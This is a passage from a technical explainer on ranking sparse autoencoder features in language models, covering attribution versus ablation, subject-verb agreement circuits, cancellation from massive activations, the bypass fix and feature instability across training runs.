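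The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps between the question and the answer. Most would have been hard to find by looking at the most active features. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature the 97th and a Los Angeles feature the 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

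The other prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and the score compared "sad" with "happy". The two most important features were one for the desire to be alone and one for sadness. Several of the most active features responded to the marker at the start of the text. Excluding those features, the one for wanting to be alone also ranked first by activation, but the next two were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Across this prompt and the Sacramento prompt, the correlation with ablation effects was 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

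A variation on the Kobe Bryant prompt shows that the ranking depends on the question as well as the subject. When Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the answer, the Bryant and Lakers features had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The features for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as we would expect, because naming the rival doesn't require knowing the state.

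They describe the Sacramento prompt as somewhat cherry-picked. When they chose a different alternative token, the ranking sometimes contained features broadly related to trivia or geography, which may steer the model toward naming some city. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the prompt or the output, with no recognizable steps in between. They suspect that in those cases the intermediate steps happen before or after the middle layer.

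These comparisons support attribution as a quick way to rank features, but they don't measure how concentrated the score is in a few features. Eight of the top ten features could match whether those ten carry 90% of the score or 20%. To measure that, researchers have to remove everything outside the selected set.

### How many features subject-verb agreement needs

Marks and colleagues ran that test on subject-verb agreement, using Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each pair of prompts differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and the score compared the two forms of a verb. The sentences had four structures, from simple ones like "The parents" to ones with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, like "The secretaries near the cars". They selected features on one set of sentences and measured faithfulness on another.

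They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and counted each feature at each token position as a separate node. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia and about 500 did in Gemma, averaged over the four structures. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the behavior, so the most important ones were also necessary.

An L0 of 50 counts the active features in one SAE on one token, so it isn't directly comparable with a total of 100 nodes across SAEs and tokens. The researchers evaluated only the later two-thirds of each model, because the early layers respond to specific words that differed between the two sets of sentences. In Pythia, that leaves four layers with three SAEs each, or 12 SAEs. If each had an L0 of 50, a six-token sentence would have 12 × 6 × 50 = 3,600 active features, and 100 nodes would be about 3% of them.

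Marks and colleagues also treated the SAE's error at each position as a node, so some nodes aren't features. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Each error is a whole vector that could contain many concepts, so a circuit of 100 nodes may depend on more than 100 concepts.

The errors can be important because the usual SAE loss doesn't measure their effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues note that Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train SAEs to minimize the change in the model's output distribution instead. This training gives an SAE less reward for using active features on parts of the activation that don't affect predictions, so we would expect it to need fewer active features for the same increase in cross-entropy.

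Subject-verb agreement was less concentrated in a few features when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For a case study, Marks and colleagues chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, but the features were still understandable. Some detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted the matching verb form. Others detected where the relative clause began and ended, which let the model carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause.

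Finding the important features can also help make a classifier less reliant on an irrelevant cue, as the first version of the paper showed (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced test data, its answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. A person then read the features with the largest effects on the classifier, and the researchers ablated those unrelated to profession. Accuracy for profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

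#### Neurons can be as concentrated as features

In the same experiments, it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of the gap between neurons and SAE features came from the choice of neurons and the attribution method. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs gather into a few features an effect the model spreads over many neurons.

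An MLP block computes its neuron activations by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a final matrix then mixes them into the output vector. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the output vector as neurons, although nothing in the architecture encourages a single entry to have its own meaning. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the final matrix, they needed about a hundredth as many units for the same task in Llama 3.1 8B.

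They closed the rest of the gap with RelP, another attribution method. During the backward pass, RelP treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the normalization layers' scaling factors. This makes the model locally linear without changing its output on the prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients. For each structure, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them in the original model on 40 other pairs. About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the neuron set about as compact as the set of SAE features.

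This result shows that a model can depend on a few units even when nearly all of them are active. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons for each token, and its activation function almost never gives exactly zero, so an L0 computed on the neurons would be close to 459,000. Yet about 200 of them, counted separately at each position, are enough to determine the verb form.

#### Searching for a smaller set

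Taking the top $k$ features from a ranking doesn't guarantee the smallest sufficient set, because the ranking scores each feature separately. Two highly ranked features may be redundant with each other, in which case one could be replaced by a feature that contributes something different.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an alternative that learns which features to keep. It gives each feature an adjustable mask value and trains all the values together to preserve task performance with as few features as possible. By the end of training, each value is either zero or one. The resulting sets were smaller than those from earlier methods and recovered more of the logit difference. The tasks included subject-verb agreement and detecting a wrong key in a Python-style dictionary. The researchers also used what they learned about the model's procedure to write inputs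 that made the full model fail in predictable ways.

The number of features found by ranking is therefore an upper limit on the number needed for a given faithfulness. The trained mask lowers that limit, but an even smaller set may exist.

#### The score removes what both answers share

All of the agreement results use short sentences built from templates and a choice between two tokens. This makes the effects look more concentrated than they would be for the whole prediction. Suppose a feature activates when a verb should come next and adds 3 to the logits of both "is" and "are". Its effect on their difference is zero, so it won't appear in the ranking, although without it the model might not produce a verb. Mean-ablation also hides features like this, because it preserves whatever all the sentences have in common.

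The 100 nodes in Pythia are therefore the ones that help choose between singular and plural, and predicting the verb itself would take more nodes. When the score is cross-entropy, every feature that raises the correct token above any of its competitors counts. By that measure, the weaker activations in the earlier Pythia-70M experiment still mattered as a group.

Marks and colleagues also built circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviors, such as predicting a comma in a date. These behaviors come from natural text, but each is still narrow. A question with many acceptable continuations could involve many more features, and a low count on subject-verb agreement is not evidence against this.

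### Features that are silent at the final token

The model predicts the next token from the final position of the prompt, but attention blocks in later layers can move information there from earlier tokens. Examining only the features active at the final position can therefore miss some that affect the prediction. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature active only on "Turkey" can affect the answer without adding to L0 at "speak". If the prompt has six tokens and an L0 of 50 at each, there are 300 feature activations to consider, and only 50 of them are at the final position.

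Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how often this matters. They studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each, on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They selected features whose activations were statistically related to the answer. For each selected feature, they compared two predictions of the effect of ablating it at every position after the first. One came from the feature's gradient, and the other from a linear probe that relates the answer to the feature's direction at the final token.

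The probe predicted essentially no change for 37% of the selected feature-task pairs in GPT-2 and about 29% in each Gemma model, even though the attribution was larger. Almost none of these features fired at the final position. The share was only 4% in Llama, but just 23 pairs were selected there.

The cutoff for a negligible effect was very low, at one thousandth of a standard deviation of the answer's log-probability. These percentages show that features inactive at the final token often have some effect, but far fewer might pass a higher cutoff. A method that measures only the final token will still assign all of these features an effect of zero.

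The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of ablations with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for features it can't detect.

#### Why a strong association can go with no effect

Association and effect can differ even when token positions play no role. Suppose two features always have the same activation on natural text, but the later layers use only the second. Both features predict the answer equally well, and collecting more such text won't help distinguish them. Ablating the second feature changes the answer, but ablating the first doesn't. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations of activations and outputs usually can't determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction in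 which the observed activations never varied.

On the Turkey prompt, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed this, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the latter had been lowering the probability of the answer. The first ablation changed the activation four times as much as the second, measured by length. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

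In a broader and more informative comparison, they selected up to ten features for each task by several methods and measured the effect of ablating each whole set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every combination of model and task. Compared with the statistical method used for the original selection, attribution did better in three of the four models but worse in Gemma-2-2B.

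Guo and colleagues also tested the first-order estimate by adding multiples of a feature's direction to the activation. When the shift was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still predicted the sign of the resulting change almost every time. At five times that size, it was off by more than half for most features. Zero-ablation never moves any one position by more than the feature's own activation, so it stays within the range where the estimate worked well.

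### How many output tokens one feature affects

Gao and colleagues measured a different kind of sparsity, how concentrated a single feature's effects on the logits are, which is easy to mistake for a small number of important features. They ablated one feature at a time in GPT-2 Small and recorded the change in every vocabulary token's logit at 16 positions, the ablated one and later ones. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Then they computed the participation ratio of the remaining changes and divided it by the number of changes.

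The result was 10 to 14% for SAE features, which is equivalent to an equal change in about 5,000 to 7,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at each position. Removing a single number from the residual stream gave about 60%. Random changes would give about 64%, or $2/\pi$, which is the squared mean absolute value of a normally distributed number divided by its mean square. The SAE features therefore had much more selective effects than the model's own coordinates, although each still affected thousands of tokens.

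The effects can be arranged in a table with one row for each feature and one column for each output token. Gao and colleagues measured how concentrated the effects are along a row, which is different from the number of features behind a prediction. To find the features that carry a prediction, we look down a column, or at the difference between two columns if the score compares two answers.

Rows can be concentrated when columns are not, and vice versa. If 50 features each raise the logit of "Sacramento" by 0.1 and affect no other token, every row has only one nonzero entry, but no small group of features accounts for the prediction. If one feature changes thousands of logits and the other 49 change none, its row is dense, but it alone accounts for every prediction.

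Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher $k$ had more selective features, except at $k = 512$, where the trend reversed. Their measure also covers 16 positions per feature, so it averages over many tokens that have little to do with any particular answer. A researcher who wants to know why the model predicted "Sacramento" still has to rank the features by their effect on that token.

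## When removing one feature at a time misleads

Ranking features by their individual ablation effects is reliable when the effects are additive, as they were in the example with a score of 4.94. When features interact, removing them one at a time can miss features that matter and exaggerate the importance of others.

### Redundancy

Suppose the score equals the larger of two features' activations, and both activations are 5. Removing either feature leaves the other at 5, so the score doesn't change and both features have an ablation effect of zero. Removing both lowers the score from 5 to 0. Ranking features by ablation effect would put these two at the bottom, even though the score depends only on them.

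Suppose a score equals the larger of two feature activations, which are 5 and 4. Removing the larger feature lowers the score by 1, and removing the smaller one does nothing. These individual effects add up to 1, but removing both features lowers the score by 5. Attribution would assign 5 to the larger feature and zero to the smaller one. Both methods therefore give the smaller feature zero, even though it alone would keep the score at 4 if the larger one were removed.

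### Cancellation

Suppose two features add the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) to the reconstruction. Their sum is (2, 0), so the pair has no net effect on the second axis. Removing one feature leaves (1, −5) or (1, 5). The first axis loses half its value, and the second is off by 5.

Removing one feature gives a squared error of 1 + 25 = 26, but removing both gives only 4. If the later layers are sensitive to the second axis, each feature will look essential because of its contribution along that axis, even though the two contributions cancel.

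### What ablation inserts and what it leaves in place

Setting a feature to zero may give the later layers a value they rarely receive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the choice of zero arbitrary and says it can push the model well outside its usual range of activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) divides the damage from an ablation into the loss of the component's information and "spoofing", in which the inserted value gives the rest of the model false information. Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature than for an attention head, because most features are at zero on nearly every token. But if a feature is always strongly active at the start of a text, a zero there is abnormal.

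Later layers may also compensate for a removal. Suppose removing a feature lowers the score by 2 directly, but a later layer recovers some of the same information from another token and adds back 1.5. The measured effect is 0.5, so the feature looks like one that never contributed much.

Guo and colleagues leave the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation when they ablate a feature, so if the error contains part of the concept that feature represents, it can act as a redundant copy.

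### Mean-ablation and joint ablation

Mean-ablation keeps the model closer to its normal activations than zero-ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two on whole attention heads and MLPs. Zero-ablation was more damaging, so maintaining good performance required keeping more components.

Mean-ablation doesn't solve redundancy. If both features in the first example average 3, replacing one with its average still leaves the score at 5. Mean-ablation helps with cancellation only if the average is close to the feature's actual value, which it often isn't for a sparse feature. A feature with an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere averages 0.1, so mean-ablation is almost the same as zero-ablation.

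*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing a component with the constant that least harms the model's performance. This reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it, because every possible value may convey some information to the later layers. It also doesn't reveal the importance of a redundant feature, because removing that feature already causes no measured harm and no other replacement can cause less.

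Joint ablation, which removes several features at once, correctly measures an effect of 5 for the redundant pair and no error on the second axis for the canceling pair. But it is hard to know which features to remove together. With 50 active features there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the effect of a group doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to each member.

### Massive activations and the top of the ranking

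In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that cancellation can dominate importance rankings in real language models. The cancellation arises from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first. Early MLP blocks produce these activations, which turn those tokens into attention sinks that receive a large share of the attention from other tokens.

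The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few very large activations can determine this direction. In the middle of GPT-2, only about 1.4% of tokens have unusually large activations, but PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds. They ranked features by how much cross-entropy rose when they zero-ablated each one. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own.

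Removing a single feature could raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17%, which is a rise of about 0.16 nats in cross-entropy. In most of the models, features this important were less likely than minor features to recur across training runs, although we might expect the model and the data to determine them more strongly. The last column of the table gives the result after a fix that removes the first principal component (PC1) before training.

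| Model | PC1's share of variance | Recurrence, whole dictionary | Recurrence, top 50 | Recurrence, top 50 after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
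| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-70B, for which there were only two runs, 62% of the top 50 features did not recur, compared with 44% of all features.

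The problem is limited to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features recurred, as did 60% of the top 300. Over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. But researchers use the top of the ranking to pick features to study.

#### Many ways to rebuild one direction

The canceling pair can show why the top features differ between runs. Let PC1 be the first of three axes. The vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, −5, 0) add up to (2, 0, 0), and so do (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5). Both pairs reconstruct the signal perfectly with two active features, so TopK training favors neither. The cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is 1/26, or about 0.04, so neither pair would count as recurring in a dictionary that contained the other.

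Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a signal along a single direction without error. They call the features that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles" and identify them by the squared cosine between their decoder direction and PC1. This alignment is 0.038 for the features in the example, and real tiles have an alignment of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred across runs. Features below the alignment cutoff recurred at the normal rate, and the rare features pointing almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run.

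To find out why removing a tile does so much damage, they split the vector that each top-50 feature adds into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Removing only the outside part reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, even though the reconstruction of PC1 was unchanged. Across nine models, the range was 71 to 107%. (It can exceed 100% because the effects of the two parts don't have to add up.)

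This rules out the loss of PC1 as the main source of the damage, but it doesn't establish cancellation. The two Gemma models also gave about 106%, although most of their top features are not tiles. An ordinary feature's direction lies almost entirely outside PC1, so removing only that part is nearly the same as removing the whole feature.

Delisle and Tan provide more convincing evidence by measuring cancellation directly. For a group of features unusually aligned with PC1, they added up the squared lengths of the parts outside PC1 and divided the total by the squared length of the sum of those parts. A ratio near 1 means little cancellation, and a higher ratio means more. The ratio was 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups, while for aligned groups it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

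Joint ablation also supports this explanation. These are the effects of removing Qwen's top 50 features, in nats:

| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate ablations | All 50 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The total damage happens to be similar whether we remove these features together or add up their separate effects, but its source is different. As a group, the features matter mainly because they rebuild PC1, which barely shows up when we remove them one at a time. In GPT-2, the totals also differ. Removing 455 features aligned with PC1 at once did 2.39 nats of damage, about half of the 4.83 nats we get by adding up the separate effects of the top 50 alone.

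#### Other measures of importance

Switching to mean-ablation didn't help. Recurrence of GPT-2's top 50 was 4.0%, compared with 5.5% for zero-ablation. We would expect this if the tiles are active mostly on the rare tokens with massive activations, because their average activations would then be close to zero. Recurrence was 12.5% with attribution and 7.0% with integrated gradients.

Replacing each positive activation with another positive value of the same feature, while leaving zeros unchanged, raised recurrence in GPT-2 to 83%. The inserted zero therefore caused much of the problem there. In Pythia-1.4B, recurrence reached only 27.5% with the same method.

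Whether a component looks essential can also depend on which average replaces it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 part of GPT-2's activations with its overall average, cross-entropy rose by 0.80 nats. Replacing it with the average for the same token position raised it by only 0.004 nats. GPT-2 relies on this component, but almost everything it uses from the component is the same at a given position in every text.

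### The same L0 with a different ranking

TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations. In the example, each of the canceling features needs an activation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, if the decoder directions have length one. The pair's activations sum to 10.2, while a single feature along PC1 would need an activation of 2. A penalty on the sum of the activations should therefore discourage cancellation.

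Delisle and Tan added such an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five SAEs at each of four strengths:

| Penalty weight | Mean L0 | Recurrence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.00 | 6.4% |
| 0.03 | 63.97 | 14.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.80 | 52.1% |
| 0.3 | 63.47 | 94.9% |

The share of variance left unexplained outside PC1 stayed at about 13.9% throughout. The most important features went from almost entirely different between runs to almost entirely the same, but this change was not detectable from the reconstruction error or from L0, which was 64 in both cases.

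With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one feature along PC1. But the share of the partly aligned features that recurred rose from 3% to 72%, so the penalty mostly made different runs converge on the same arrangement. The penalty's weight also needs careful tuning. In another GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of the gradients, a weight of 0.3 turned off nearly every feature and L0 fell to 0.05.

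Initializing one feature along PC1 also changed the ranking without changing L0. Recurrence of the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one. However, the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

L0 can also be misleading for a single token. On GPT-2's tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had an alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01, compared with about three on ordinary tokens. Most of the active features on those few tokens therefore helped rebuild a single direction.

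Other SAE designs fit the same explanation. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks their activations, had a top-50 recurrence of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no such penalty, had the same problem as TopK. Gated SAEs penalize the gate but not the activation size, and their recurrence in GPT-2 was 11%. Adding a penalty on activation size raised recurrence to 98%, and L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

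### Removing the component before training

The fix that Delisle and Tan propose, called bypass, keeps PC1 out of the SAE altogether. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation, $\mathbf{v}_1$ a vector of length one along PC1, and $c = \mathbf{v}_1 \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$ the amount of PC1 in the activation. The SAE trains on what remains after subtracting the average and the PC1 part, and both go back in before the model continues:

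$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + c\,\mathbf{v}_1 + \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu} - c\,\mathbf{v}_1)$$

The model still receives the signal that its attention sinks need, and the SAE can use its active features for everything else. In the models where important features had been less likely to recur, recurrence of the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction also improved. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. Splicing the reconstruction into Qwen raised cross-entropy by 0.065 nats, 44% less than the 0.115 nats for the ordinary SAE. Bypass stores one extra number per token, $c$. When the researchers cut $k$ to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept between 68 and 80%.

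Ordinary scores understate this kind of error because they include PC1, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is about $(1 - w_1)$ times the unexplained share outside PC1. The ordinary Qwen SAEs left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

Published SAEs have this problem to different degrees. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside PC1 is typically about twice the reported share. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the reported share on unfiltered text, but close to the reported share after excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. The Qwen Team had also removed such tokens from the training data.

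#### Correcting an existing ranking

When ranking features in an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude those with an alignment of 0.01 or more. This removed only 0.7 to 3.9% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across runs. The new top features also had much smaller effects. In GPT-2, the average effect fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of the importance in the original ranking belonged to features that change from run to run.

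Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings are more useful on subject-verb agreement. They chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and copied in those features' activations from a sentence with a different subject, trying to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they left out the aligned features, it worked only 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

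When the researchers instead chose 20 features by how well each predicted a label, bypass changed classification accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The tiles seem to cause most of their harm when researchers select features by importance.

#### Where the problem is absent

The Gemma 2 models, where PC1 holds less of the variance, did not have this problem, and bypass changed their results only slightly. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B did not have it either. PC1 holds only 11% of the variance there, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. However, Gemma was unaffected only when the ranking came from ablation. Ranking Gemma-2-9B's features by the size of their attribution, summed over tokens, gave a recurrence of 16%, below the 58% for its whole dictionary.

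In some models, the first token is the main reason feature rankings are misleading. Excluding it from the loss used for ranking raised GPT-2's top-50 recurrence from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This may not be enough for Qwen, where the first principal component still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the exclusion.

### Features that change and subspaces that recur

Bypass makes the top features recur, but only 44 to 68% of the whole dictionary recurs with or without it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this broader instability by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, an L0 of 64 and a different random start. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and recurred in at most 5%.

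Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable features by removing random groups of each. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged both reconstruction and prediction much more. Automated descriptions also referred to letter patterns, such as words containing "wr", more often for unstable features, and to phrases more often for stable ones.

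This need not contradict the finding that the most important features recur least, because the two experiments measure different things. Random groups represent typical features, and typical important features were also slightly more likely to recur in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Removing features in groups also makes canceling contributions less of a problem. Massive activations probably mattered less in the 96 SAEs, which explained 89% of the variance, whereas SAEs dominated by PC1 explained 99.6% in GPT-2.

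Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run covered largely the same subspace, or set of directions, as those of another. Suppose part of the activation lies in a plane. One SAE might learn three directions in it, 120 degrees apart, and a second SAE might learn those directions rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active features, but the closest directions from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Removing one feature therefore has a different effect in each SAE, while removing all three eliminates the same plane in both.

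Delisle and Tan confirmed in a toy model that features can be unstable between runs when their concepts share a plane. The model had 80 ordinary concepts and 20 that shared a plane. Features for the ordinary concepts recurred in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Delisle and Tan don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause. The evidence for a shared subspace is weaker for the features aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, they measured an overlap between runs of 0.68, compared with an expected 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size.

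Stability also varies between SAEs with similar L0 values. At an L0 of about 60, the unstable share was 0.3% for ReLU with an L1 penalty, 3.4% for JumpReLU and 9.8% for TopK, although the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance. Among TopK SAEs, lowering $k$ from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62%. The features at the lower L0 weren't necessarily better, because if too few active features lead an SAE to blend concepts that occur together, every run may learn the same blend.
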